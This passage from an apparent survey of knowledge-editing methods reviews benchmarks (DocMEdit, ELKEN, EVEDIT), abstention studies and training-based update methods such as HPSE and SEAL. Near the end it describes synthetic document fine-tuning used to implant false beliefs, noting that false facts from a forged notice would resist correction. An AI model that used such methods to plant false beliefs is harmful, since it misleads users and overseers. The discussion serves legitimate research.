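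### Five grades of support

An expected answer can have more or less support from the edits. These questions about the Corven notice cover the range:

| Support for the answer | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| An edit states it | Who bought Corven Robotics? | Aldmoor Group |
| Several edits together entail it | Who does Corven's chief executive report to? | Mei Lin |
| Edits and old knowledge entail it | Who will Priya Nair report to from June? | Tom Berg |
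| The edits only make it likely | Will the finance chief stay another year? | Less likely than before |
| The edits leave it open | Where does Ana Ruiz work now? | Unknown |

The grade depends on what the model already knows as well as on the text. If a model never learned that Nair heads a division, it can't work out the answer to the question about her, so "unknown" is the best answer it can give.

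Removing a fact often leaves open what should replace it. Hase and colleagues give the example of a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. That update does not determine the new address, and several are about equally plausible. Even when new information clearly bears on a question, it can be hard to say how strongly. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much. A benchmark with one correct answer per question has to leave such cases out, accept "unknown", or reward guesses.

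### What DocMEdit's village item tests

Zeng and colleagues call DocMEdit extrapolative and say that a model must combine the edited facts with its existing knowledge. Its targets would then belong in the third row of the table, but the Belle Bay and Aremark items require less of the model, because a supplied fact already states each change. They classify MQuAKE as not extrapolative, although many of its questions combine an edited fact, such as a new citizenship, with an unedited one, such as that country's capital. The label therefore separates DocMEdit from earlier benchmarks less clearly than the paper suggests.

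The item on the village of Ashaghy Gushchular does go beyond its facts, which place it and two neighbouring villages in Shusha District until 5 December 2023. The changes in the target have very different support:

| Change in the target | Support |
|---|---|
| Adds that the village was in Shusha District until 5 December 2023 | The facts state it |
| Stops giving Shusha as the present district | The word "till" in the facts implies it |
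| Gives Khojaly as the present district | Open, or at most likely |
| Drops the alternative spelling "Ghushchular" | None |

Khojaly is correct because a law of 5 December 2023 moved the three villages there. Before that they had formed an exclave of Shusha District, almost inside Khojaly District, so a model with information about the local geography could make a good guess. But Ashaghy Gushchular had only 247 inhabitants in 1986, and a model like GPT-J or Llama2 probably contains little information about the area around it. The supplied facts don't rule out the other districts of Azerbaijan.

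The older models in DocMEdit's tests could only write "Khojaly" by guessing, and a newer model might remember it from the updated article, so writing it wouldn't show that a model had inferred it from the edited facts. This item tests inference only by checking whether the model stops placing the village in Shusha.

The paper's error analysis gives a second version of the item. In that version, the target still places the village in Shusha District, then adds that it was part of that district until December 2023. This is presumably a copying mistake, since the two sentences contradict each other.

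DocMEdit's word-overlap score, DR, encourages guessing on this item. Suppose ROUGE counts single words and weights precision and recall equally. The target's two changed sentences total 27 words. The next table scores four possible outputs. All add the sentence about leaving Shusha, and all but the last drop the alternative spelling.

| District in the opening sentence | Status | DR |
|---|---|---|
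| Khojaly | true but unsupported | 100 |
| Some other new district | false and unsupported | 96 |
| None, only "a village in Azerbaijan" | true and supported | 92 |
| Shusha, as before | contradicts the facts | 74 |

DocMEdit scores a wrong guess at the district higher than an output that leaves the district out, because the guess still matches the words "in the … District of". No part of its scoring rewards leaving the district out, even though that is the best-supported option.

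### The check with human annotators

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the updates are well supported because their hand-corrected and automatic data agree, with scores of 81.17 on DR and 89.71 on DE. DE seems most likely to be the share of new triples that remained after the corrections. If so, about one in ten had no support.

Logan and colleagues found something similar when they checked FRUIT. About 90% of the names in the automatically collected updates remained after correction. Several annotators also corrected the same 100 articles, and their versions scored 87.4 on word overlap with each other. An agreement of 81 between people and an automatic procedure is therefore fairly close to the agreement among people.

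These averages are good evidence that most of the new text has some support, but weak evidence about details like the new district, Khojaly. The extracted triples for the village leave Khojaly out, so DE would not change if an annotator deleted it. DR would change little, since a version with the opening shortened to "a village in Azerbaijan" would still score 92 against the original target, as in the table. An average of 81 is therefore possible even if many targets contain one detail that a model can only guess.

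Logan and colleagues used another measure that would catch such details. It counts the words in names that appear in the new text but not in the old article or the evidence. They applied it to their systems' output, but it would work just as well on DocMEdit's targets, where it would flag "Khojaly". Removing these details matters even more for training data because, as Logan and colleagues point out, unsupported claims in the targets can teach a model to make things up.

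### What goes wrong in DocMEdit's outputs

Zeng and colleagues read 100 outputs for each combination of model and method and sorted the faulty ones into four types:

| Error | Share of faulty outputs | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: adds unsupported content | 78.4% | Gives Ian David George the nicknames "Tata Ian George" and "Tata" |
| Ignored fact: leaves out a supported change | 8.6% | Leaves the article on Ashaghy Gushchular as it was |
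| Style change: rewords text that should stay the same | 7.7% | Rewrites the definition of the middle class |
| Misread fact: tries to use a fact but gets it wrong | 5.3% | Turns the article on Aremark into one on Østfold |

Invented content is clearly the main problem, but the 78.4% figure combines results from very different conditions. The main results cover 23 combinations, and in 11 of them the prompt contained no new facts because the model was either unedited or had its weights edited. An unedited model in this test has no source for the update, so almost anything it adds will be a hallucination. The paper does not break the errors down by method, so we can't tell from the figure how often a model invents content when the prompt contains the right facts.

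FRUIT offers a rough comparison. Logan and colleagues inspected the output of their largest system, a version of EDIT5 with 3 billion weights, which had the evidence in its input. It made correct, supported updates in half of the articles, unsupported updates in about a third, and no update in 14%. The most common unsupported content was wrong numbers and dates. Supplying the facts therefore reduces invented content but does not eliminate it, even in a system trained for the task.

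The definition of hallucination also conflicts with the village item. A model that wrote "Khojaly" would be adding content that the facts don't support, which Zeng and colleagues define as hallucination, but the same word would count as a success in DR.

### Questions about an event

Peng and colleagues avoid this conflict by including "unknown" among the expected answers. Their benchmark, ELKEN, has 1,515 edits, each a short description of an invented event. In one, Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. The questions about his transfer cover four of the five grades:

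| Question | Expected answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Which club does Messi play for? | Inter Milan | stated |
| Which league does he play in? | Serie A | needs the old fact that Inter Milan plays in Serie A |
| How will Inter Milan's ticket revenue develop? | It will probably rise | made likely |
| Who is the captain of Inter Miami? | Unknown | left open |

Messi was Inter Miami's captain, so the old answer is now wrong, but the event description names no successor.

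For the factual questions, Peng and colleagues wrote templates for 16 types of event, such as a player moving to a new club. Three annotators listed the facts that each type of event would change, and the researchers combined the lists. They then filled the templates with well-known people and organisations from Wikidata. Drawing an editing boundary by hand in this way is practical, but it works only for types of event that somebody has thought through in advance.

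In the most favourable test, the prompt included the right event, so the model did not have to retrieve it. The table shows the percentage of factual questions answered correctly. An event counts as correct only if the model answers every question about its consequences correctly.

| Model | All questions | Whole events | Answer is a name | Answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 49.9 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 28.2 |
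| TULU 2 | 63.8 | 30.5 | 76.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 26.6 | 73.8 | 50.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.1 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.6 | 24.3 | 73.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 79.9 | 63.6 |

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The models score much lower on whole events than on single questions, mostly because getting an event right means answering all of its questions correctly, and an event has just under four on average. If GPT-J had an independent 49.9% chance on each question, it would get about 7% of events entirely right. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would get about 31%. Both did somewhat better than that, presumably because some events are easier than others. The gap is therefore not evidence of a separate difficulty with whole events, but it still matters in practice because a reader who relies on an updated article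 needs every consequence to be right.

The correct answer is "unknown" for 797 of the 2,171 test questions, so a program that always answered "unknown" would score 37%. GPT-J's 49.9% is only about 13 points higher. Every model except GPT-3.5 did worse on the "unknown" questions than on those with a name as the answer. Exact-match scoring may explain part of this gap, because a model that replied that the new captain had not been announced would be right in substance but would get no credit.

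### Old knowledge and premature "unknowns"

Peng and colleagues marked 393 questions whose answers depend on an old fact as well as the event, such as the one about Messi's league. They separately tested whether each model could recall the old fact.

| Model | Recalls the old fact | Correct when the old fact is needed | Correct when it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.7 | 62.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 84.5 | 52.7 | 70.5 |
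| GPT-3.5 | 82.2 | 23.3 | 76.0 |
| TULU 2 | 73.3 | 59.9 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 49.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-J | 43.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

GPT-4 knew nearly all the old facts but correctly answered only 62% of the questions that depended on them. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail to recognise that the event changes the answer. Another possible explanation for GPT-3.5's results is that it answered "unknown" whenever the event description did not contain the answer. This would explain why it did unusually well when the correct answer was "unknown" and very badly when it had to add an old fact.

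Newer models can make the same mistake. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 nano had to decide whether a statement followed from a list of artificial facts. Without an "unknown" option, it worked through the chain of facts and correctly answered "true". With the option, it abandoned the derivation and answered "unknown". It answered correctly again when the researchers removed the option. A benchmark that accepts "unknown" as a correct answer therefore risks rewarding a model that stops too early, unless it also has enough questions that require inference. ELKEN includes both questions that require inference and questions whose correct answer is "unknown".

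### Other ways of storing the event

Fine-tuning did far worse in ELKEN. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only the three open models on the event descriptions. Afterwards, the share of factual questions answered correctly was 2.3% for GPT-J, 4.7% for TULU 2 and 4.1% for Mistral. They did not test ROME or MEMIT, which they considered unsuitable for events.

For the same people and organisations, ELKEN also includes questions whose answers the event should not change. GPT-4 gave the same answer to only 56.9% of these once the event was in its prompt. Some of the other answers may have changed only in wording, since the comparison again required an exact match.

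SERAC, an editor that stores edits in an external memory, is meant to prevent this by using a classifier to decide whether a question needs a stored edit. With GPT-4, it raised locality to 80.6%, but correct answers to the affected questions fell from 73.5% to 31.4%. The classifier evidently missed many questions that the event affected only indirectly. A question about Inter Miami's captain, for example, does not mention Messi or a transfer.

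### Predictions about what an event makes likely

The tendency questions, such as the one about ticket revenue, test the fourth grade. GPT-3.5 generated them, each with three possible answers. Two annotators checked every test question, and Peng and colleagues dropped those on which the annotators disagreed.

When the prompt included the event, GPT-3.5 chose the expected answer 91.6% of the time, GPT-4 89.3%, Mistral 88.0% and GPT-J 49.6%. GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage because it was answering questions it had written.

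The high scores also don't necessarily show that the models used the event. Fine-tuned Mistral chose the expected answer 65.4% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing, although it had learned almost none of the factual changes. Its answers to unrelated tendency questions had not changed, so the fine-tuning had probably altered very little. Much of its score must come from common sense the model already had. Scores for the unedited models would show how much, but the main results do not include them.

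Open-ended questions were harder. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as correct. GPT-4's own answers got a 5 in 73.0% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 66.6% and GPT-J's in 13.7%. A person regraded 120 answers and broadly agreed with GPT-4 on the ranking (a correlation of 0.74), but gave an average mark of 4.15, compared with GPT-4's 4.34. When every factual and open-ended question about an event had to be answered correctly, GPT-4 succeeded on 29.2% of events and GPT-J on 0.9%.

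Even a perfect score would not cover everything the fourth grade requires, because the expected answer gives the direction of a change but not its size. A model that became certain of higher ticket revenue would get the same credit as one that considered it 60% likely.

### EVEDIT's undecidable questions

The EVEDIT benchmark pairs each edit with a description of an event to make the deduction anchor clearer. Liu and colleagues tested whether editing methods can use those descriptions. They drew 500 events at random, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote five questions about each. One of the five had to be undecidable from the description, with "I don't know" as the expected answer. In one event, the musician Toko Yasuda takes up the piano in 2024. The undecidable question is how many hours a day she practised, since the description mentions "countless hours" but gives no number.

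ROME, MEMIT and similar methods cannot take a description as input, so GPT-3.5-turbo split each event into three to six triples. For in-context editing, the researchers put all the descriptions in the prompt. They also proposed a method of their own, Self-Edit, which makes the model produce its own training data:

1. The unedited model writes questions about the event.
2. With the event in its prompt, the same model answers them. It should reply "I don't know" if the event does not settle the question.
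3. Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to each question by first reciting the event and then giving the answer. The event is no longer in the prompt.

At test time, Liu and colleagues removed the recited event and scored only the answer. Self-Edit thus works like in-context editing, except that the model generates the context from its own weights.

The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7B-Chat on questions that the event answers. UniEval, a trained evaluator model, scored how consistent each answer was with the event and how natural it sounded. Scores are shown on a scale from 0 to 100. The columns differ in how many events the model had to handle at once. PMET is related to MEMIT, and the GRACE results are from the better of its two settings.

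| Method | 1 event | 10 events | 59 events | 100 events | Naturalness, 1 event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 34.7 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 83.3 |
| ROME | 34.4 | 33.6 | – | – | 65.5 |
| MEMIT | 34.2 | 34.0 | – | – | 63.0 |
| PMET | 35.0 | 35.4 | – | – | 81.4 |
| GRACE | 44.1 | 44.3 | – | – | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the description | – | – | 34.7 | 32.2 | – |
| Self-Edit | 52.3 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 81.6 |
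| Descriptions in the prompt | 73.9 | 66.2 | 49.5 | – | 89.8 |

ROME and MEMIT did not change consistency and made the answers much less natural. After an edit about the metal band Anaal Nathrakh, the model edited with ROME repeated "Birmingham" dozens of times. Plain fine-tuning did not help either. It moved Yasuda's discovery of the piano from 2024 to 2025 and her concert from 2025 to 2028. A second version of the test, with unfinished sentences instead of questions, gave broadly the same ranking.

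In-context editing scored far higher than Self-Edit with one event, but slightly lower with 59, the most that fit into LLaMA2's prompt. This drop reflects a weakness of the set-up more than of in-context editing itself, because there was no retriever to select the relevant event description. A retriever that found the right description would make the task similar to the one-event case. Self-Edit's advantage is that its score hardly changes with the number of events.

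Consistency is an imperfect measure of correctness. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when Yasuda discovered her passion for the piano. The in-context model replies that she played the violin until 2023. Liu and colleagues label this a success, although the reply agrees with the event without answering the question.

### Self-Edit and "I don't know"

Consistency is even less useful for the undecidable questions, because "I don't know" neither agrees nor disagrees with an event. For Self-Edit, Liu and colleagues therefore counted how often the model gave that reply and how often it was right to:

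| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sentences | 27.9% | 26.0% | 26.9% |
| Questions | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |

Precision is the share of the model's "I don't know" replies that were correct, recall is the share of undecidable questions that received one, and F1 combines the two. These scores are very low. One question in five is undecidable, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 33%, which is higher than Self-Edit's F1 on either test.

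The figures also imply that the edited model replied "I don't know" to about 19% of the unfinished sentences and 22% of the questions. It had learned roughly how often to give this reply but was only slightly better than chance at giving it in the right cases.

The training data may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues print five questions and answers that the model wrote about Yasuda. The answer to how many hours she had practised is correctly "I don't know". But the answer to how long she had played the violin professionally is ten years, which appears nowhere in the event. Fine-tuning on that example trains the model to output a made-up fact. Using a stronger model, or separately checking that the event supports each answer, would probably help, and neither would require a different editing method.

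### Abstention after many edits

Most research on abstention, a model's refusal to give an answer it can't support, concerns unedited models, and the problem is unsolved even for them. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length fail on unanswerable questions. Its scoring is more flexible than ELKEN's exact match because a language model judge accepts any reply that admits a lack of knowledge, expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question.

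*DeclineCraft* (2026) makes a distinction that suits document updates, between admitting that one doesn't know something and denying, without support, that it exists. After Messi's transfer, a model could abstain by saying "I don't know who captains Inter Miami." If it said "Inter Miami has no captain," it would be making a new factual claim that the transfer does not support. *DeclineCraft* does not count such denials as correct abstentions, because a source's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the thing doesn't exist.

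Editing can make abstention harder by changing how confident a model is. Hasegawa et al. (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that on tasks that require understanding meaning, editing tends to raise accuracy more than it raises the probabilities of the predicted tokens. A system that answers only when the model's probability is above a fixed threshold would then withhold some answers that the edit had made correct.

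Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, looked at facts that the edits had not touched. The test gives a model a question $q$ and a passage $c$, which may agree or conflict with the answer the model remembers. It then compares the remembered answer $y_{\text{mem}}$ with an alternative $y_{\text{alt}}$:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

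A value far from zero means that the model strongly prefers one of the two. If this confidence reliably predicts whether a decision is correct, a system can answer when the value is far from zero and abstain otherwise. To measure how well it does so, Anand ranked the decisions from most to least confident and calculated the error rate among the top decisions at every possible cut-off. The average of these error rates is effectively the area under the risk-coverage curve.

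Two models with the same accuracy can score differently on this measure. Suppose each gets two of four decisions right. If the first model is most confident in its two correct decisions, its error rates at the four cut-offs are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. If the second is least confident in its correct decisions, its rates are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which average 0.79. Abstaining when unsure would lower the first model's error rate and raise the second's.

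Anand applied 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MMLU, the set of exam questions, served as a check on general ability.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, same size as the LoRA edits | 62.5% | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.102 |
| Random noise, most severe | 37.25% | 0.088 |

The unedited model also scored 62.75% on MMLU, so the cautious LoRA edits did no visible harm to that score. But they made the model's confidence a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Noise strong enough to ruin the MMLU score made confidence less unreliable than the edits did, which suggests that the effect comes from editing and not from general deterioration. However, the LoRA model had also deteriorated more generally, since its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had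 roughly tripled.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The main test used 174 facts, and on Mistral the rise varied from 0.047 to 0.149 when only the order of the edits changed. Every value was still far above the rise from matched noise.

The damage also appeared when the models wrote free-form answers from retrieved documents. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 47.1% after the LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. This was a stress test, since few real searches return such a set. Still, it shows that weight edits can make a model worse at using retrieved text, which matters to anyone who plans to edit some updates into the weights and retrieve the rest.

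## Training the model to use the new facts

A language model can usually reason with a new fact in its prompt, but often can't when an editor has written the fact into its weights instead. One family of methods addresses this by putting the document in a model's prompt and having the model generate text about it, such as consequences, questions with answers, or restatements. The edited model then trains on that text without the document. Self-Edit, which trains a model on its own answers about an event, is one example. The methods differ mainly in who or what works out the document's consequences, and some skip that step.

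### Copying a model that has the document

In context distillation, two copies of a model predict the next token of the same text $x$. The teacher has the document $c$ in its prompt and the student does not. Training changes the student's weights $\theta$ until its probabilities match those of the teacher, which keeps the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x)\ \big\|\ P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

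*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) used this method to teach models about new entities. For each entity, a generator model received a one-sentence definition and wrote five continuations of up to 40 tokens. The student then learned to match the teacher's predictions for the tokens after the entity's name. If the definition doesn't help to predict a token, the teacher and student give it nearly the same probability, so training on that token hardly changes the weights.

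The definition only implied the answers to some test questions. After learning that *Dracula* is a horror series, for example, a model had to complete "Dracula makes me" from a list that included "scared". GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 65.3% when GPT-3.5 wrote the continuations, and to 58.2% when GPT-2 XL wrote them itself. With the definition in the prompt, it scored 64.1%.

A harder test used real Wikipedia sentences about entities from 2022 and measured perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-Neo's perplexity fell from 31.0 to 25.3 with distillation and to 21.9 with the definition in the prompt, so distillation gave a bit over 60% of the benefit of having the definition in the prompt. The content of the continuations mattered little. When Padmanabhan and colleagues used continuations about other entities and put the right name in front of each, perplexity still fell to 26.7, so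 the student evidently learns mostly from the teacher's probabilities.

These entities were new to the models, so there was little old knowledge to replace. On false facts from CounterFact, distillation succeeded in 79.3% of edits to GPT-2 XL, but the locality score fell from 53.7 to 22.8.

### HPSE: a teacher that sometimes takes over

HPSE, the method from *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, applies distillation to whole passages. It is meant to let the edited model answer questions about a single fact from an edited passage, such as who runs Corven Robotics (decomposition), and combine several edited facts in one inference, such as whom Corven's chief executive reports to (composition). For the Corven notice, the generic editing prompt would be "Introduce Corven Robotics".

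HPSE builds on a form of distillation in which the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. The student then learns to correct the kind of text it would actually write. However, it may never write anything about the new facts for the teacher to correct, which the researchers call a coverage failure. For example, one passage about the rapper Tyler, the Creator lists three of his albums and several collaborators. When the researchers prompted Qwen2.5 to introduce him, it wrote about his birth and an early group instead. The published part of its answer never mentions the albums, so the teacher cannot correct what the student would write about them.

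Their remedy is to let the teacher write some of the tokens. Let $P^*$ be the teacher's probabilities, $P_\theta$ the student's, and $y_t^*$ the teacher's most probable token at position $t$. The teacher writes the token if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise the student does:

$$\log P^*(y_t^*) - \log P_\theta(y_t^*) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad P^*(y_t^*) > \kappa$$

With the settings used, $\tau = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, the teacher writes a token only if its probability for that token is above 30% and more than about 7.4 times the student's. For example, if the text so far is "Corven's chief executive is" and the teacher gives "Tom" a probability of 90% while the student gives it 1%, the teacher writes "Tom" and the student can continue from there. If the student already gives "Tom" 20%, the ratio is only 4.5 and the student writes its own token. As the student learned, the share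 of tokens written by the teacher fell from 26.8% in the first round to 1.7% within three rounds.

The loss combines distillation on this mixed text with ordinary training on the passage:

$$\mathcal J = \mathbb E_{y}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \big\|\ P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big] - \lambda \log P_\theta(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the editing prompt, $y$ is the mixed text, $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$, and $\lambda$ is 1. An edit takes five rounds, each with one mixed text of up to 128 tokens and eight training steps. The method needs no outside model and works with any editor that trains by gradient descent.

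The researchers also prove that stepping in gives the student more to learn from. If the student gives each new token a probability below $e^{-\tau}$, its chance of writing $j$ of them in a row is below $e^{-\tau j}$. For three tokens and $\tau = 2$, that bound is about 0.25%. The student alone therefore almost never finishes a long new name, while the mixed text always includes the whole name. The proof covers a single round with a fixed student, so it doesn't show that the trained model ends up better.

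For three of the four models tested, the prompt instructs the teacher to use only the passage and not to infer anything beyond it. The fourth model's prompt also instructs the teacher to add nothing. HPSE therefore has no step that derives consequences from the new facts. It trains the model to restate the facts in text close to what the model would write itself, and any reasoning at test time has to come from abilities the model already had.

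### How much HPSE improves

To test decomposition, the researchers used UnKEBench's sub-questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the answers. They also measured how much a model's answers to different sub-questions differ from each other. A model that answers every question by reciting the whole passage scores low on this measure.

For composition, they took MQuAKE cases with two to four new facts and had Gemini expand each fact into its own passage. The multi-hop questions combine all the facts in a case. A case counts as correct if the expected answer appears in the response to any of three phrasings of its question. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights:

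| Method | Sub-questions | Diversity | Single facts | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 15.3 | 88.3 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| UnKE | 25.3 | 87.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.6 | 86.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| AnyEdit | 30.6 | 83.2 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| COIN (reimplemented) | 53.4 | 56.5 | 43.9 | 10.7 |
| FT-M | 23.1 | 84.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| FT-M with HPSE | 30.9 | 87.1 | 29.6 | 8.7 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 32.0 |
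| LoRA with HPSE | 58.5 | 61.5 | 83.2 | 54.7 |

MEMIT recalled about 1% of the new facts but got 6% of the multi-hop cases right, presumably by luck, so multi-hop scores between 5 and 10 are weak evidence that a model can use the new facts. The paper's averages for UnKEBench include diversity, which has no value when the answers are wrong, so MEMIT's average of 40.9 is misleadingly high.

The rise from 32.0 to 54.7 with LoRA is by far the clearest gain. In one case, the edits made Louis XV a follower of Christian Science and Ibn Saud its founder. When asked who founded Louis XV's religion, the plain LoRA model identified the religion as Christian Science but named a made-up Parisian mystic as its founder. With HPSE, it answered Ibn Saud.

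Better recall could explain most of this gain. If a question needs three facts and the model recalls each one independently, LoRA's 73.3% on single facts would give about 39% on multi-hop questions, and HPSE's 83.2% would give about 58%. The gain is therefore weak evidence that HPSE teaches a model to combine facts. The failure to combine facts is clearer for COIN on Llama-3.1, which recalled 75.7% of single facts but scored only 12.0% on multi-hop questions, compared with the 43% that the same calculation would give.

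COIN's answers on Llama-3.1 also had a diversity of only 17.4, because the edited model recalled facts largely by repeating the passage. Asked when a novelist's first book appeared, it gave the year and then kept reciting the passage, while the model edited with HPSE stopped after one sentence. On Qwen2.5, HPSE's diversity is only five points above COIN's and slightly below plain LoRA's.

The researchers also removed parts of HPSE to see which ones matter:

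| Training with LoRA on Qwen2.5 | Single facts | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| Self-distillation only | 65.4 | 33.3 |
| Self-distillation and passage | 81.7 | 51.3 |
| Self-distillation with step-in | 82.1 | 52.0 |
| All three (HPSE) | 83.2 | 54.7 |

Self-distillation needs something to introduce the new facts, and ordinary training on the passage does this almost as well as the step-in rule. Adding the rule to ordinary training raises the multi-hop score by 3.4 points. The multi-hop scores are all consistent with a test of 150 cases, so that difference is probably five cases and could be due to chance. After ten edits in a row, the rule's advantage was six points.

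HPSE added only 2.3 points to FT-M's score on multi-hop questions across the four models, compared with 9.9 for LoRA. FT-M changes a single matrix here, while LoRA adds small matrices in every layer, so FT-M may have too little capacity to store the new facts.

Sequential edits were harder still. On Llama-3.1, LoRA with HPSE scored 29.0 on multi-hop questions after 10 requests but 11.0 after 100, while its recall of single facts fell from 63.5 to 15.7. LoRA without HPSE scored 8.0 on multi-hop questions and 8.4 on single-fact recall after 100 requests. Adding HPSE to FT-M lowered its multi-hop score after 100 requests from 15.0 to 12.0.

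### Writing the consequences out

Other methods put the consequences into the training text. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had the model write down what follows from a new fact, discarded statements inconsistent with that fact, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In the version that worked best with few edits, the model first recalls related facts and then combines them with the new one. For the Corven notice, it might recall that Priya Nair heads a division and conclude that she will report to Tom Berg, and it would then be trained on that sentence. This applies the editing boundary in practice, with the facts the model recalls as the anchor. If the model doesn't recall Nair's role while writing, its answer about who she reports to stays the same.

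Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2 (7 billion weights) on MQuAKE, where many questions combine new facts with old ones. The table gives accuracy in percent. MeLLo keeps the edits in an external store and retrieves them.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Implications using related facts | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
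| Both kinds of implication | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

Training on the consequences clearly helped, but most of the advantage disappeared as the edits accumulated. Deductive Closure Training also made the model better at using a fact in the reverse direction. When the training sentences named a celebrity's parent, the model correctly answered 48.3% of questions about that parent's child with Deductive Closure Training, compared with 2.2% with plain fine-tuning. On reversed descriptions, such as naming the ninth chancellor of Germany, accuracy with Deductive Closure Training was only 10.7–15.7%.

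A model may not know which consequences are worth writing down. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained it to choose. Their method, SEAL, gives a model a passage and has it write several lists of implications. Each list trains a separate copy, and each copy answers questions without the passage. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write lists like the one that helped most. These are the percentages of questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly without the passage:

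| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage itself did almost nothing. SEAL's advantage over GPT-4.1 is tiny for one passage but larger for 200. Evaluating one list of implications takes 30–45 seconds, because a model must be fine-tuned and tested each time. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage would take four to six hours if the lists were evaluated one after another. To train the model that writes the implications, Zweiger and colleagues also needed questions with known answers. They used SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases in the passage. The scores therefore show that writing implications helps a model remember what a text states,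 but not that it helps the model learn what the text leaves unstated. When the passages came one at a time, performance on earlier ones gradually declined. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), has the model write its own templates for the training text instead of using SEAL's fixed ones.

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses far more training text for each fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A separate model plans and writes news articles, papers and textbook passages set in that world, then criticises and revises them. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 trains on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. The web texts and a marker at the start of each synthetic document keep the model from bringing up the new fact in unrelated answers.

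The long description can specify which existing facts still hold once the new fact is introduced, so the model doesn't have to infer them. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the description could state whether the length of a year on Earth changes or some mechanism preserves it.

Slocum and colleagues tested consequences several steps away from the implanted fact. After implanting the falsehood that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, they asked the models to write smart-oven code and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models used the implanted facts widely, except for the most absurd ones. AlphaEdit, given the same descriptions as separate single-sentence claims, failed to generalise. The training text contained 40,000 documents per fact, so it may have included some of the tested consequences, but the models still had to apply them to write the code and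 make the estimates.

Models given the same facts in a prompt also generalised well, but they often abandoned the facts when another model argued against them. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept them. That is an advantage when the update is correct, but the implanted facts in this study were false, so false facts learned from a forged notice would also be hard to correct by argument.

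*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a way to avoid training a model separately on each new fact. The researchers fine-tuned a model once on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag. This taught the model to treat whatever fact is in the tag as it treats knowledge from its original training. The method comes close to separate training on some tests and falls short on others. The model's rate of belief in the tagged facts kept rising as the researchers added training facts.

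### Networks that produce the weight change

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, moves most of the cost to a single training phase. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, trained one to modify the gradient that a model gets from a new statement. If $\tilde W$ are the weights after the modified update, and $(q_i, a_i)$ are $P$ questions and answers about the fact's consequences, the hypernetwork learns to minimise

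$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log P_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

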